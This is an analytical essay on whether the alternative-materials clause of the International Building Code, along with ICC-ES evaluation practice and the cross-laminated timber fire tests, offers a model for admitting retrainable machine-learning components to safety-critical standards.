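# Alternative-materials clauses in building codes as a model for admitting learned components to safety-critical standards

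## Building codes, safety standards and components that learn

An alternative-materials clause in a building code lets an official approve a material, design or method of construction that the code does not prescribe. The applicant must show that the alternative is equivalent, meaning that it performs at least as well for the intended purpose as what the code prescribes. Shopping malls counted as an alternative design until 1982, according to Thornburg's *Secrets of the Research for Alternate Building Materials* (2024), a course for building officials.

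Standards for safety-critical software, such as software that flies aircraft or stops machinery, have a similar gap. They list methods for software that programmers write out as instructions, but have no settled place for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A clause like the one in building codes could allow such components. But an approval covers the version someone tested, and developers can retrain a learned component the following month. The conditions around it can also change even if nobody alters the component.

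### Building codes

A building code is a set of regulations for the design, construction, alteration and maintenance of buildings, written in mandatory language. In many countries a ministry or government agency sets a single national code. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025), independent organisations, most of them private and non-profit, write model codes. State, local, tribal and territorial governments adopt these in whole or in part, or write their own. The best known model codes come from the International Code Council and the National Fire Protection Association. The Council's International Building Code covers commercial buildings and larger residential ones, and a separate code covers houses. The computer security researcher Carl Landwehr notes in *Metaphorical Cybersecurity and Building Codes*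 (2013) that a model code has no legal force until a government with authority over construction adopts it.

Enforcement is mostly local. A builder submits a permit application describing the planned work, the building department approves or refuses it, and inspectors visit during or after construction. Thornburg tells trainees that the building official, who enforces the code for the jurisdiction, has final authority on what complies.

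Much of the technical detail is in separate documents called standards, which cover narrow matters such as a material's composition or the load a structure must bear. NIST, the US government's institute for standards and measurement, calls them the principal building blocks of model codes. The National Fire Protection Association describes a code as setting out what to do and a standard as setting out how to do it, and the Congressional Research Service repeats this description.

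### Prescriptive and performance rules

Building rules can be prescriptive, specifying the material, or performance-based, specifying the result and leaving the means to the builder. London adopted a prescriptive rule after the Great Fire of 1666, requiring new buildings to have brick or stone exteriors. Santa Barbara adopted a performance rule after the earthquake of 1925, requiring structures that could withstand horizontal forces. Both examples come from *Regulatory Tales* (Landwehr, 2021), a talk on the history of technical regulation.

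Modern codes mix the two, sometimes on the same subject. The International Code Council's *Chapter 7 Fire and Smoke Protection Features*, part of the International Building Code, lists the thickness that different walls need for a given fire rating. A wall of solid clay or shale brick must be 2.7 inches thick for a one-hour rating, 3.8 inches for two hours and 6 inches for four. A builder who lays 3.8 inches of brick has a two-hour wall and doesn't need a fire test to prove it. Under the Massachusetts State Board of Building Regulations and Standards' *Code of Massachusetts Regulations*, the listed materials "shall be assumed" to have their ratings. Checking compliance takes little more than a tape measure, and Thornburg remarks that people typically argue only about the tolerance.

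Under the same chapter, a wall can also be rated by a standard furnace test, ASTM E119 or its counterpart UL 263. The laboratory exposes one face to a fire that follows a set temperature curve. It records how hot the other face becomes and whether escaping flame or gas ignites cotton waste. The rating is based on how long the wall resists the fire. If an interior wall's two faces differ, the laboratory normally tests the wall from each side and uses the shorter time. The wall's materials matter much less under this method because the evidence is how the wall performs in the fire test.

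Landwehr thinks performance rules are better for innovation, but points out that someone then has to demonstrate that the product meets them. Performance rules also demand more judgment from the official, who has to tell acceptable solutions from unacceptable ones. Prescriptive rules spare everyone that work, but *New standardization for structural fire protection variances*, an article from the International Code Council, describes designers who pick a listed assembly with the right rating and do no engineering, which leaves the true fire resistance of the finished structure unknown.

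The alternative-materials clause, section 104.11 of the International Building Code, gives products a third route to approval. Chapter 7 refers builders to it when their construction fits neither the accepted tests nor the accepted tables and calculations. Officials still judge the alternative against the prescriptive rules. Thornburg teaches them to work out the intent of a requirement and then look for equivalent performance. For example, the intent of requiring 3.8 inches of brick in a fire wall is two hours of fire resistance.

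### Safety-critical standards

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. A safety-critical standard sets out what developers must do and what evidence they must keep before a regulator or independent assessor accepts such a system.

Landwehr's talk describes how flight-control software got a numerical reliability requirement. In the 1970s aircraft makers began to build planes in which computers moved the control surfaces, and they asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) what the software had to achieve. The FAA first answered that it should be as reliable as the wings. Developers said they could not certify software to that standard and asked for a number. They got a maximum failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight, or one failure in 100 million ten-hour flights.

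That is a performance rule, but it has no equivalent of the furnace test. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. The FAA therefore asked developers to show the rate by analysis, and in practice certification depends heavily on how they build the software. The current document, DO-178C, dates from 2012. Under it, developers record the software in detail, from the system requirements down to the machine instructions that run on board, and trace each level to the next and to the tests.

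A software standard resembles a prescriptive code in that it lists methods that assessors accept in place of a direct measurement of safety, much as the brick table lists constructions that officials accept without a new fire test. Software standards can also allow alternatives, as building codes do. Landwehr quotes a description of DO-178C as an "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. But a development method is less direct evidence of safety than a fire test on a wall. Landwehr and Valdes (2017), in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda for Power System Software Security*, distinguish confidence in the people who wrote a program, confidence in the process they followed, and examination of the program itself. They call examination the strongest of the three, but say it is often impossible through testing alone because a program can be in far too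 many states to try them all.

### Components that learn

Suppose a camera stops a factory press when a worker's hand comes too close. A programmer would struggle to write rules that recognise a hand despite gloves, sleeves, shadows and odd angles. So the developers collect 100,000 photographs of the press (the numbers here are invented), label each one "hand" or "no hand", and use them to train a component that contains a few million adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the component's answer with the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Because nobody has written a rule for hands, an assessor cannot trace the requirement "stop for a gloved hand" to a particular line of the program.

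The developers keep some photographs out of training as a test set, because a component can do well on its training photographs by relying on coincidental features of them. Suppose the test set has 5,000 pictures with hands in them and the component misses 20. The measured miss rate is 0.4 percent, and allowing for chance in the choice of pictures, the true rate is probably between about 0.25 and 0.6 percent. If the developers then fix the parameters and install the camera, the component is a frozen model, whose parameters stay the same until someone releases a new version.

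A change to the component can make the 0.4 percent figure wrong. Suppose that a year later the developers retrain the component, meaning they train it again, with added photographs of a new type of glove. The new version misses only 12 of the same 5,000 hands, but it may have corrected 13 of the old misses and introduced 5 new ones. Those 5 are regressions, cases the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. If they all show a hand entering from the left, the press has become more dangerous for whoever stands on that side, even though the average miss rate has fallen.

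The figure can also become wrong even if the component doesn't change. If the factory installs dimmer lamps, or the workers switch to grey gloves that match the steel, the same model can miss more hands. This is data shift, a change in the inputs from those the developers used for training and testing.

Let R(f, P) be the chance that component f misses a hand under conditions P. The test estimated R(f₀, P₀), the miss rate of the original version in the original factory. Retraining replaces f₀ with f₁, and data shift replaces P₀ with P₁. An approval based only on R(f₀, P₀) does not establish R(f₁, P₀) or R(f₀, P₁). Developers often retrain because conditions have shifted, so the two changes also interact. A regulator who forbids retraining removes the risk of regressions but leaves the camera unable to pick out grey gloves.

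Retraining and data shift also differ in who can notice them. The developer chooses to retrain, and the retraining has a date and a version number, so a rule can require the developer to report it. Data shift may happen without any decision by the developer, so someone has to monitor the camera's results in use to notice it.

*The Engineer's Dilemma* (Naser, 2025), a review of the legal position of engineers who use machine learning, deals mainly with retraining. Naser argues that engineers cannot presume an earlier approval still holds once a model's architecture or training data change substantially, and that a legal framework should define what triggers re-approval. Naser's examples are a significant change of architecture, further training on materially different data, and the discovery of a structural deficiency traced to the algorithm. Only the last would catch data shift when the model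 itself is frozen, and only after the deficiency exists.

It is also hard to know how far a test result applies beyond the test conditions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with car crash tests. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a theory of what causes the damage. They have no such theory for AI models, so a good benchmark score puts no reliable limit on the risk in daily use. The cases in the brick table can be ordered as crash speeds can, since a thicker wall lasts longer. With the press camera, nobody can say in advance that grey gloves are a harder case than red ones. The difference is large but probably one of degree, given the concession in the International Code Council's own article about listed assemblies in real fires.

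### Earlier proposals to borrow from building codes

Landwehr and Valdes trace the idea of a building code for software to 2012. Landwehr (2013), in *A Building Code for Building Code*, starts from the complaint that forty years of research have taught people how to build reliable software but not to put the lessons into practice. A later column in *Communications of the ACM*, *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*, compares security specialists to firefighters in a town whose builders keep putting up firetraps. Landwehr wanted the industry to agree on a code before any legislature acted, and wanted the code to rely on simple inspections, such as automated checks for known types of programming error.

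The column does allow for exceptions. Builders sometimes need waivers because a requirement does not fit the situation, and Landwehr expects that software may need "a basis for waivers" too. But a waiver excuses the builder from a requirement, whereas an alternative-materials clause keeps the requirement's purpose and requires proof that something else serves it equally well. Reviewing that proof is also likely to take the intensive expert work that Landwehr hoped to keep out of the code, fearing that qualified reviewers would become a bottleneck.

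Workshops later drafted codes for medical devices and power systems. The power-system draft comes closer to the language of equivalence. It requires an established method of secure development but does not specify which one, and vendors who include third-party software must show that it gives "equivalent assurance" against accidental vulnerabilities. This test covers only one aspect of security in third-party software and does not provide a general route for admitting things the code leaves out.

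CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has made the fullest use of the building-code model for AI. Its *Building Code* is one entry in a collection of patterns, or reusable solutions, for governing AI. It cites Landwehr and proposes minimum standards that developers must meet to get approval or liability insurance. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) has a stricter version in which nobody may sell an AI system until an assessment authority approves it. CSIRO lists delay among the drawbacks, along with the time it may take to enact a code. Builders use the alternative-materials clause to avoid much the same delay, but neither text includes such a clause.

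In *A Building Code for Digital Infrastructures*, republished by the research institute TRAILS, David Broniatowski and Joseph Simons argue for codes for large social media and AI systems. They take the International Code Council as a model and call for independent inspectors and standardised records of how a platform behaves. They too leave out the alternative-materials clause.

A search of research preprints for the clause by name found no proposal to use it to admit learned components to safety-critical standards. Naser comes closest, citing section 104.11 as a possible legal basis for engineers to design buildings with the help of machine learning. Under this scheme, the engineer would notify the regulator, submit benchmark comparisons and test results, and go through independent peer review. The outcome would be approval, conditional approval or refusal. An earlier article, *Integrating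 Machine Learning Models into Building Codes and Standards*, proposes using such models to supplement the formulas in the codes themselves, also by establishing equivalence.

Naser, however, writes about a design tool. Its output goes into drawings that an engineer can check before construction begins, and retraining the tool later does not change the building. The press camera keeps making decisions for years after it is approved. Even for the design tool, Naser leaves standards bodies to work out what equivalence would mean.

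## The clause in the International Building Code and the reports behind it

The International Building Code defines equivalence as a comparison on a short list of properties. Until the 2024 edition, one sentence of section 104.11 set out this comparison. SBCA's *Alternative materials and Research reports*, a commentary from a building-components trade association, quotes the 2015 wording, which required an alternative to be "not less than the equivalent" of what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety. Supporting data had to come from "approved sources", and an official who refused an alternative had to give reasons in writing. The 2024 edition moved the clause to section 104.2.3 and divided it into numbered steps.

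### The clause step by step

*2024 IBC Update*, Thomas's course for building officials, sets out the new text. The code is "not intended to prevent" the use of a material, design or method that it does not prescribe, provided that the official has approved it. The official must approve any alternative that they find satisfactory and in compliance with the steps that follow. The Washington Association of Building Officials objected to this duty while the text was in draft. In a comment included in the International Code Council's *BCAC PC Report* (2022), it asked for wording that would permit approval rather than require it, leaving officials more flexibility. The adopted text keeps the duty, although officials still judge what is satisfactory.

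The applicant submits a request, in writing where required. The alternative must meet the intent of the code's provisions, which for the brick fire wall would be two hours of fire resistance. It must also be, "for the purpose intended", no worse than the prescribed construction in quality, strength, effectiveness, durability, fire safety, and safety in other respects. The official can ignore properties that are irrelevant to the product, but the alternative must be no worse in all the others, so a panel that is stronger than the prescribed one but rots sooner does not qualify.

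"Fire safety" replaced "fire resistance" in this list, which made the comparison broader but vaguer. The change's proponents wanted officials to consider how easily a material ignites, how fast flame spreads over it and how much heat and smoke it gives off, as well as how long it holds back a fire. They put these properties in a separate sub-clause, which the committee that heard the proposal deleted. Two associations of fireproofing contractors then complained that "fire safety" was now undefined, and asked for "fire resistance" to be restored as its own item. The adopted list does not include fire resistance, and officials have to decide for themselves what fire safety covers.

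Tests must be large enough in scale to predict how the product will perform once installed. A small piece of panel that survives a flame in the laboratory may reveal little about how a whole wall with joints and cavities would perform. According to the International Code Council document, the proposers added this rule mainly because an earlier change had put alternatives involving the fire performance of foam plastics under the clause. The Washington officials wanted the rule to say "simulate" instead of "predict" and to make clear that full-scale tests are not always necessary. They gave the example of a fire department that checks an unlabelled tent by burning a tiny piece of its fabric. The adopted text keeps "predict" and adds a parallel paragraph on fire tests. For the press camera in the previous section, the question would be whether 5,000 stored photographs predict what the camera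 will do above a working press, and adding more photographs of the same kind would not answer it.

Whoever carries out the tests must be acceptable to the building official. If no recognised test method exists, the official must also approve the test procedure.

The applicant can support the request with an evaluation report from an approved agency, meaning a testing, inspection or certification body that the official recognises. That recognition must cover the product, and the official must separately approve the use of the report for the specific installation. The agency must identify its criteria in the report and supply them to the official where required.

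Applicants can also use other reports, for example one by an engineer working on a single building. Such a report must describe the criteria, tests and analysis that justify equivalence. The official decides whether its author is qualified, and can require the stamp of a registered design professional. For any application, the official can also require peer review by an independent reviewer the official approves.

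An official who refuses the alternative must still state the reasons in writing. The department keeps the application and the final decision in its official records for at least five years or for as long as the building exists, unless other regulations set a different period. The Washington officials pointed out that some jurisdictions keep permit records for the life of the building, while others have no records of houses after a few years.

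The 2024 edition also has a new exception for performance-based alternatives that comply with the International Code Council's Performance Code, a separate model code. The exception does not apply to structural materials or structural designs. Someone proposing an unusual beam must therefore still show that it is equivalent to what the Building Code prescribes, even if it would meet the Performance Code's objectives.

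### The 2022 proposal and the adopted text

Most of this text began as a 2022 proposal from two committees of the International Code Council and a Texas fire department. The International Code Council document gives their reasons. The clause had hardly changed since the first edition of the code in 2000, apart from a provision on research reports added in 2003. The proposers thought its original drafters expected officials to review alternatives project by project, with tests and calculations attached to each permit application. Manufacturers now obtain one report on a product and use it for many projects in many jurisdictions. An error in such a report can affect far more buildings than an error in one engineer's calculations, and the proposers wanted stricter rules for the bodies that issue these reports.

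The committee that heard the proposal removed most of those rules.

| | 2022 proposal | 2024 code |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues an evaluation report | An approved agency with accreditation to evaluate or certify products | An approved agency |
| Products the agency may evaluate | Those within its accreditation | Those within the official's recognition of the agency |
| Criteria | Named in the report, developed with public input and open to public review | Named in the report and given to the official where required |
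| Alternatives that the code specifically prohibits | Excluded | No such exclusion |
| Application | In writing | In writing where required |

The committee reasoned that an engineering firm without accreditation may still be the right body to do the work. It also wanted officials to be able to approve small modifications in the field. It approved the revised proposal nine to four, and the opponents said the whole package had become too complex to evaluate thoroughly.

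The proposers had argued that accreditation shows an agency follows a consistent process, and that public criteria let industry experts, building officials and others help decide how to judge equivalence. If a report lacks these safeguards, they said, the official has to review the method of evaluation as well as the product. The adopted text leaves that work to the official. Under it, an agency can write its criteria in private, test a product against them and name them in the report. For a learned component, the criteria would include the choice of test photographs and the highest acceptable miss rate. By adjusting these, an agency could get almost any result it wanted.

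The other important deletion was a restriction that kept applicants from using the clause for anything the code prohibited. The proposers thought that if members of the International Code Council had voted to disallow something, an applicant should not be able to get around the vote with an analysis. The clause would have remained open for things the code had never contemplated. The Washington officials called the restriction controversial and asked for its removal, and the adopted text omits it. If a software standard already advised against learned components, a committee adding an alternatives clause would have to decide whether applicants could use the clause to get them admitted.

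### How a product gets an evaluation report

Evaluation services in the United States developed alongside the regional organisations that wrote building codes. Beaton, in *The evolving code evaluation process*, dates them from the 1960s and says they were meant to ease the burden on officials. *Who We Are*, from the ICC Evaluation Service (ICC-ES), traces the history back more than ninety years. Codes differed by region, and according to C+S Engineer's *ICC Evaluation Service marks 10 Years of nationwide consolidation, unparalleled engineering expertise*, a manufacturer that sold nationwide would probably have had to buy three reports. On 1 February 2003 the four existing services merged into ICC-ES, a non-profit subsidiary of the International Code Council with its own management and staff.

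Suppose a company makes house wrap, a sheet that builders fix around the frame of a house to keep out water and draughts. The company applies to ICC-ES with a product description, test reports and a fee, and ICC-ES assigns a member of its technical staff to the application. If a standard cited in the code already covers the product, a simpler document called a listing may be enough. Evaluation reports are meant for innovative products, where the code is unclear and no national standard applies.

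ICC-ES evaluates such a product against acceptance criteria, which are the tests and limits for products of that kind. Its online directory lists 397 sets of criteria. Structure magazine's *Evaluation of Innovative Building Products* mentions criteria for joist hangers, which are brackets that hold up floor beams, and for bolts glued into concrete. If no existing criteria fit, the staff draft new ones in consultation with the applicant and with input from interested parties, according to ICC-ES's *Criteria Development*.

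A committee consisting only of code officials then votes on the draft. Its members, volunteers from across the country, hold public hearings three times a year. According to Ellis's *Construction referees* (2018), they approve criteria by majority vote, and only if products that meet the criteria will also meet the intent of the code. Some of the process is closed to the public. For example, ICC-ES's *Rules of Procedure for the Canadian Evaluation Committee* (2024) restrict confidential client matters to closed meetings.

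Under its *Alternative Criteria Process* (2025), ICC-ES posts some proposals on its website for 30 days instead of holding a hearing. During that time, anyone can comment and the committee members vote by ballot. The staff can still send a proposal to a hearing if the responses raise major issues. According to Structure magazine, this route is for minor revisions, criteria that have a precedent, and subjects that are non-structural, do not involve life safety and already have accepted industry standards.

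Once the criteria exist, the manufacturer has the product tested. The laboratory must normally be independent and accredited for that type of test, although ICC-ES accepts others in special circumstances. The manufacturer submits the results with installation instructions, engineering calculations and factory quality-control documents. ICC-ES reviews the technical and manufacturing evidence separately. An inspector visits the factory before ICC-ES issues a first report.

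ICC-ES publishes the report free on its website, and the manufacturer can put the ICC-ES mark and the report number on the product's label. The first report is valid for one year, and the holder can then renew it for one or two years at a time. Inspectors return to the factory at least once a year. According to Builder's *Continuous Code Compliance with ICC-ES Evaluation Reports*, they check that the factory has made no unauthorised changes and that the product is still the one ICC-ES evaluated.

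### What a report limits

ICC-ES's *Evaluation Report ESR-1197* (2022) classifies R-Wrap, a house wrap, as a water-resistive barrier and an air barrier. The four-page report names one company, Barricade Building Products, as the holder. ICC-ES reissued it in March 2022, subject to renewal in March 2023. A builder could not rely on the report to use R-Wrap for another purpose or to substitute a similar sheet from another company.

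ICC-ES gives no express or implied warranty on the product or on any finding in the report, and it states that the report is not a recommendation to use the product. Its *General Questions*, a page of answers for applicants and officials, calls evaluation reports "only advisory" and leaves the final decision to the local authority. The official does not guarantee the product either. The 2022 proposal, in a passage intended to make existing wording uniform, shields officials who act in good faith from personal liability. If a house wrap leaks, the owner will probably have to seek compensation from the manufacturer or the builder.

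A typical report also has a section on conditions of use. Structure magazine advises engineers to check it for limits on things such as earthquake loading and fire resistance, so that they do not use a product outside the conditions it was evaluated for. They should also check that the report refers to the correct edition of the building code and version of the acceptance criteria. For the press camera, a comparable report would have to name the version of the model and the lighting, gloves and camera position for which the test results hold. These conditions would be harder to write than those for a house wrap, because the developers may not know which features of a scene the model depends on.

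### Fees, expertise and local variation

The manufacturer applying for an evaluation pays for it and also pays the laboratory. Beaton notes that ICC-ES has charged a fee for developing acceptance criteria as well. An evaluator that depends on manufacturers for its income has a reason to keep them satisfied, especially if it competes for their business.

The code's main safeguard is the official's power to decide which agencies to recognise. Structure magazine explains that section 1703 requires an approved agency to be independent and properly equipped, to employ experienced staff and to disclose possible conflicts of interest. At ICC-ES, officials who volunteer their time also vote on the criteria, which gives some protection against lenient ones, though staff consult the applicant while drafting them. Accreditation adds less than the 2022 proposal might suggest. Ellis, who favours it, says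 that by itself it mainly confirms that an agency follows a process that ensures consistency and confidentiality.

Competition between agencies has caused a dispute over the use of evaluation criteria. Beaton argues that once criteria exist and people agree on how to evaluate a product, any competent, independent and accredited agency can do the evaluation. ICC-ES treats its criteria as copyrighted publications that outsiders may buy but not use for their own reports. In a notice about its numbering system, ICC-ES complains that other agencies have issued reports based on expired versions of its criteria, so similar products have undergone different tests. ICC-ES has a commercial interest in this complaint, but the risk is real, since a manufacturer could choose the agency that uses the easiest version. The 2024 code helps officials detect this by requiring the report to identify its criteria,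 but officials have to know which version is current.

Ellis's main concern is that officials lack the time to do all this well. Ellis is a structural engineer who works for Simpson Strong-Tie, a building products manufacturer, and sits on the board of ICC-ES. Ellis writes that asking an official to approve test procedures for an unfamiliar product is somewhat like asking a referee to write the rules during the game, and then expecting every other referee to write the same ones. Ellis's solution is the evaluation service, which lets officials everywhere use one set of criteria and one report. Both of Ellis's organisations benefit from this arrangement, but the point about time would be valid even if they didn't. Time would be an even greater problem with learned components, which few building or machinery inspectors have the training to assess.

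The 2024 edition also gives officials new powers to require technical reports and peer review. *Beyond the Wall* (2026), a Building Safety Journal article by an industry group for plastic building materials, welcomes these powers. The applicant has to supply the technical report at no charge to the jurisdiction, so even a small town can get expert advice, though its official still has to choose or accept the expert.

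Evaluation reports make decisions more uniform but do not bind anyone, so one city can refuse a product that the next one accepts. SBCA objects when officials reject a report bearing a licensed engineer's seal without giving detailed written reasons. It argues that such a refusal restrains trade, and that doubts about the engineer's competence should go to the licensing board. This argument reads too much into the clause, which leaves the decision on equivalence to the official, but the text does support the demand for written reasons. States can also change the rules. Utah's amendments to the code for existing buildings, as CounselStack reproduces them, widen the definition of "approved" to include acceptance by an independent licensed engineer or architect, with submission to the official.

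### When the product changes

ICC-ES's *Classified Roofing Systems* covers combinations of roofing materials that carry a fire classification, and warns that any change to a component "negates" ICC-ES's recognition. ICC-ES accepts that the change may not affect how the roof burns, but it will not say what classification the new combination deserves until someone tests it, or a testing agency evaluates it and finds it acceptable. The holder therefore loses recognition when a component changes and must provide evidence to regain it.

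The holder of an evaluation report can apply to revise it at any time by submitting supporting data and a fee. But if the report predates the 2003 merger, the holder can make only editorial changes, such as a new address, and must apply for a new report to make a technical change.

The most detailed rule is in ICC-ES's *Rules of Procedure for PMG Product Listings* (2025), which apply to plumbing, mechanical and fuel gas products and not to evaluation reports on building materials. The holder of a listing must notify ICC-ES before modifying the product. Modifications include significant changes to the manufacturing process or quality control programme, a change of manufacturer, and changes to raw material specifications. ICC-ES then decides whether the holder must stop using the listing until it is revised. If ICC-ES learns of an unreported modification, it can suspend the listing for up to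 90 days, or revoke it, without a hearing. Annual inspections look for changes in materials and processes, and inspectors can take samples for testing. Even if nothing has changed, the product must be retested at least every five years.

Building codes sometimes let experts extend a test result to a modified product without a new test. The article in the Building Safety Journal describes how this works for NFPA 285, a fire test for complete exterior wall assemblies in which dozens of temperature sensors record how heat moves through the wall. Testing every combination of materials would cost too much, so the 2024 code allows an approved analysis based on a similar wall that passed. Manufacturers generally test the configuration they expect to perform worst in a fire, and experts then argue that the more robust variations are at least as safe. This argument depends on knowing which changes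 make a fire worse, and developers of learned components rarely have the equivalent knowledge about their components.

The plumbing rule is fairly easy to apply to the press camera. Training photographs correspond roughly to raw materials, and the training procedure to the manufacturing process. A developer who retrained the camera with photographs of a new glove would have to notify the evaluator before releasing the new version, and the evaluator could refuse to extend the old approval to it. An inspector could check a frozen model more easily than a roll of house wrap, by comparing the installed file with the approved one.

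Deciding what evidence the new version should need is harder. Retesting under the plumbing rules has to show that the product still complies with the standard, but not that it does as well as the old version in every case. That is reasonable for a pipe fitting, where the same few measurements cover most of what matters. But the retrained press camera would pass the same test with a better score, despite its 5 regressions. To catch regressions, the acceptance criteria would have to require a case-by-case comparison of the two versions and set a limit on new errors, especially errors that occur together.

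These rules address data shift less fully, because the duty to notify is triggered by something the manufacturer does. Repeating the original test after five years would not reveal that the factory had installed dimmer lamps. But inspectors also review complaint records, and ICC-ES can revoke a listing if a product repeatedly fails to perform properly, even if it still meets its specifications. ICC-ES could therefore revoke the listing of a frozen model that had begun to fail to detect hands under the new lamps, but only after repeated failures that somebody had reported.

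Manufacturers also cannot change house wrap once it is behind the cladding. A new factory recipe affects only the rolls made afterwards, so walls that officials have already approved stay the same. A software update, however, can change every press camera already in use overnight. Notifying the evaluator of the update would not be enough, because the official who approved the installation would have approved a different version. A standard that borrowed the clause would have to specify whether an update needs that official's approval again.

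## Two wood products approved before the code covered them

Cross-laminated timber and fire-retardant-treated plywood both entered American buildings as substitutes for construction that the codes prescribed. Both had passed the applicable tests, but each had a weakness that those tests did not cover. Researchers demonstrated the timber's weakness in full-sized rooms while North America still had only a handful of tall timber buildings, but the plywood's weakness became known when roofs began to fail.

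### From single buildings to a product standard

Cross-laminated timber (CLT) consists of at least three layers of boards glued together, with the boards in each layer at right angles to those in the next. Panels can be half a metre thick and 18 metres long (Zelinka, Hasburgh and colleagues, 2018, *Compartment Fire Testing of a Two-Story Mass Timber Building*). Builders use them for walls and floors, including in tall buildings that would otherwise need concrete or steel.

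American codes limited wooden buildings to six storeys. Anyone who wanted to build higher had to show that their design was at least as safe as what the code prescribed, and officials approved only a few such designs. Other countries built higher, with timber buildings of nine storeys in London, ten in Melbourne and eighteen in Vancouver. An American official could learn from an evaluation report how strong one manufacturer's panels were, but still had to judge the whole building.

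The next step was a product standard. In March 2010 APA, the trade association for engineered wood, formed a committee to write one, and the American National Standards Institute approved the first version in December 2011. The 2020 edition, APA's *Standard for Performance-Rated Cross-Laminated Timber* (2020), recounts this history. The standard, known as PRG 320, covers the boards, the glue, the panels' dimensions and strength, and factory quality control. An approved agency can certify any manufacturer's panels against it. The committee for the 2020 edition included panel and glue manufacturers, engineers, academics and a member from ICC-ES.

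The 2015 International Building Code recognised CLT made to PRG 320, but a tall building made of these panels still needed its own approval. The International Code Council therefore set up a committee on tall wood buildings to consider general rules. The committee drafted three new construction types, IV-A, IV-B and IV-C, which differed in how much timber could be left bare and how long the structure had to resist fire. The draft required a three-hour rating for the main frame of a IV-A building and a two-hour rating for the other two types.

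### The compartment fires of 2017

Smart's *Compartment Fire Testing For Exposed Wood in Tall Timber Structures* lists the committee's first objective as preventing a building from collapsing even if a fire burned through all its fuel and the sprinklers failed. Thick timber can perform well in such a fire because its surface chars and the char insulates the wood beneath. But in CLT the heat can weaken the glue. A charred layer then falls off and exposes fresh wood, and a fire that was dying down can grow again. In the worst case, the room has a second flashover, the point at which nearly everything combustible in it catches fire.

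Researchers already suspected this. Zelinka and colleagues cite studies from 2004 onwards on glues that fail below the temperature at which wood chars. They also describe tests at Carleton University in Ottawa, in rooms of 3.5 by 4.5 metres. With one bare CLT wall there was no second flashover, but with two bare walls, layers fell off and the room flashed over again. The rooms were smaller than a typical apartment, so it was uncertain how far the results applied to real buildings. PRG 320 did not yet require a test of the glue in a room fire.

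*Fire Safety Challenges of Tall Wood Buildings* (Su, Lafrance and colleagues, 2018) reports six larger tests that Canadian and American government researchers ran between February and April 2017. Each room was 9.1 metres long, 4.6 metres wide and 2.7 metres high, about the size of a studio apartment, and contained real furniture. The walls and ceiling were five-layer CLT panels, 175 millimetres thick, that were bonded with polyurethane glue and conformed to PRG 320. The researchers covered some surfaces with two or three layers of fire-resistant gypsum board, left others bare, and used two widths of opening in the outside wall. There were no sprinklers, and nobody fought the fire until the end of the test.

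| Test | Width of opening | Bare CLT (share of walls and ceiling) | First flashover | What the fire did next | Test ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 1.8 m | None | 14.9 min | Died down | 134 min |
| 1-2 | 3.6 m | None | 15.3 min | Died down | 104 min |
| 1-3 | 3.6 m | One long wall (21%) | 12.5 min | Died down, with two small flare-ups | 242 min |
| 1-4 | 1.8 m | Ceiling (36%) | 11.5 min | Died down, then grew again after 140 min | 159 min |
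| 1-5 | 1.8 m | One long wall (21%) | 11.5 min | Died down, then flashed over again after 140 min | 202 min |
| 1-6 | 1.8 m | Ceiling and one long wall (57%) | 9.8 min | Never died down | 160 min |

Gypsum board worked well in the two rooms where it covered all the timber. In Test 1-1, three layers kept the timber out of the fire completely. In Test 1-2, two layers allowed no more than 15 millimetres of charring in part of the ceiling.

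Tests 1-3 and 1-5 had the same bare wall and differed mainly in the width of the opening. In Test 1-3, which had the wide opening, the wall lost two layers over more than three hours but the fire continued to die down, so someone who had seen only that test could have concluded that one bare wall was safe. The narrow opening in Test 1-5 trapped more heat. The fire declined for about an hour before the wall's second layer came away, between 140 and 150 minutes into the test. The last gypsum board then fell from the ceiling, and later from the other walls, so all the timber caught fire. The fire reached 10 megawatts, slightly more than its first peak. About 3.6 times as much wood charred as in Test 1-3, although Test 1-5 ended 40 minutes sooner.

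Temperature sensors inside the panels showed how the layers failed. Wood chars at about 300 °C. At the second glue line of the bare wall in Test 1-5, the temperature jumped from below 300 °C to the temperature of the room, so the layer in front must have fallen before the char reached the glue. In Test 1-6, layers fell both before and after the char reached the glue. Flames broke through the ceiling joints after about two and a half hours, and one of the four ceiling panels collapsed 30 seconds after the researchers began to put the fire out.

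The code committee also had its own five fire tests, which Zelinka and colleagues ran in a two-storey building with a 9.1 by 9.1 metre apartment on each floor. The first three fires had no sprinklers and different amounts of bare timber. All three flashed over and then cooled as the furniture burned away, although some CLT came off locally in the third. In the last two, all the timber was bare. Sprinklers put out the fourth fire automatically. In the fifth, the researchers held the water back for about 20 minutes to imitate firefighters pumping water into a failed sprinkler system.

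These results look more reassuring than those of Su and colleagues, but these rooms also had more ventilation. The window openings in these rooms were about a fifth of the floor area, compared with about a twelfth in the tests with the narrow opening. Given how much the opening mattered in Tests 1-3 and 1-5, this may explain part of the difference.

David Barber, a fire engineer at Arup who advised on the 2017 tests, called them extreme in *Fire Tests Inspire More Robust Timber Product Standard*, published in the construction trade magazine ENR, and said that very few construction products face such conditions. The measurements partly support this. In all six tests, sensors that imitated sprinkler heads reached their trigger temperature within six minutes, while only the first piece of furniture was burning, so working sprinklers would probably have prevented flashover. But the committee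 had asked what would happen without sprinklers, and in three of the four rooms with bare timber the fire had not burned itself out when the researchers stopped the test.

### A new test for the glue

According to ENR, the test with the bare ceiling prompted the change to PRG 320. The code committee asked for evidence that manufacturers could make CLT that chars like solid wood, without layers falling off when the glue fails. The American Wood Council, an industry body, says panels made with a range of existing and improved glues then passed further tests. The 2018 edition of PRG 320 appeared on 6 February 2018, less than eleven months after the ceiling test. It required a room fire test and a smaller test for delamination, the separation of the glued layers.

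The Wood Council contributed $250,000 to the 2017 tests, which exposed a fault in the timber industry's own product. A group of property insurers, who would pay for burnt buildings, contributed $175,000. Because the two funders had opposing interests, a bias in either direction is less likely. The cost may also explain why case-by-case approval had not produced this evidence, since few developers would spend so much to learn about a product that their competitors also use.

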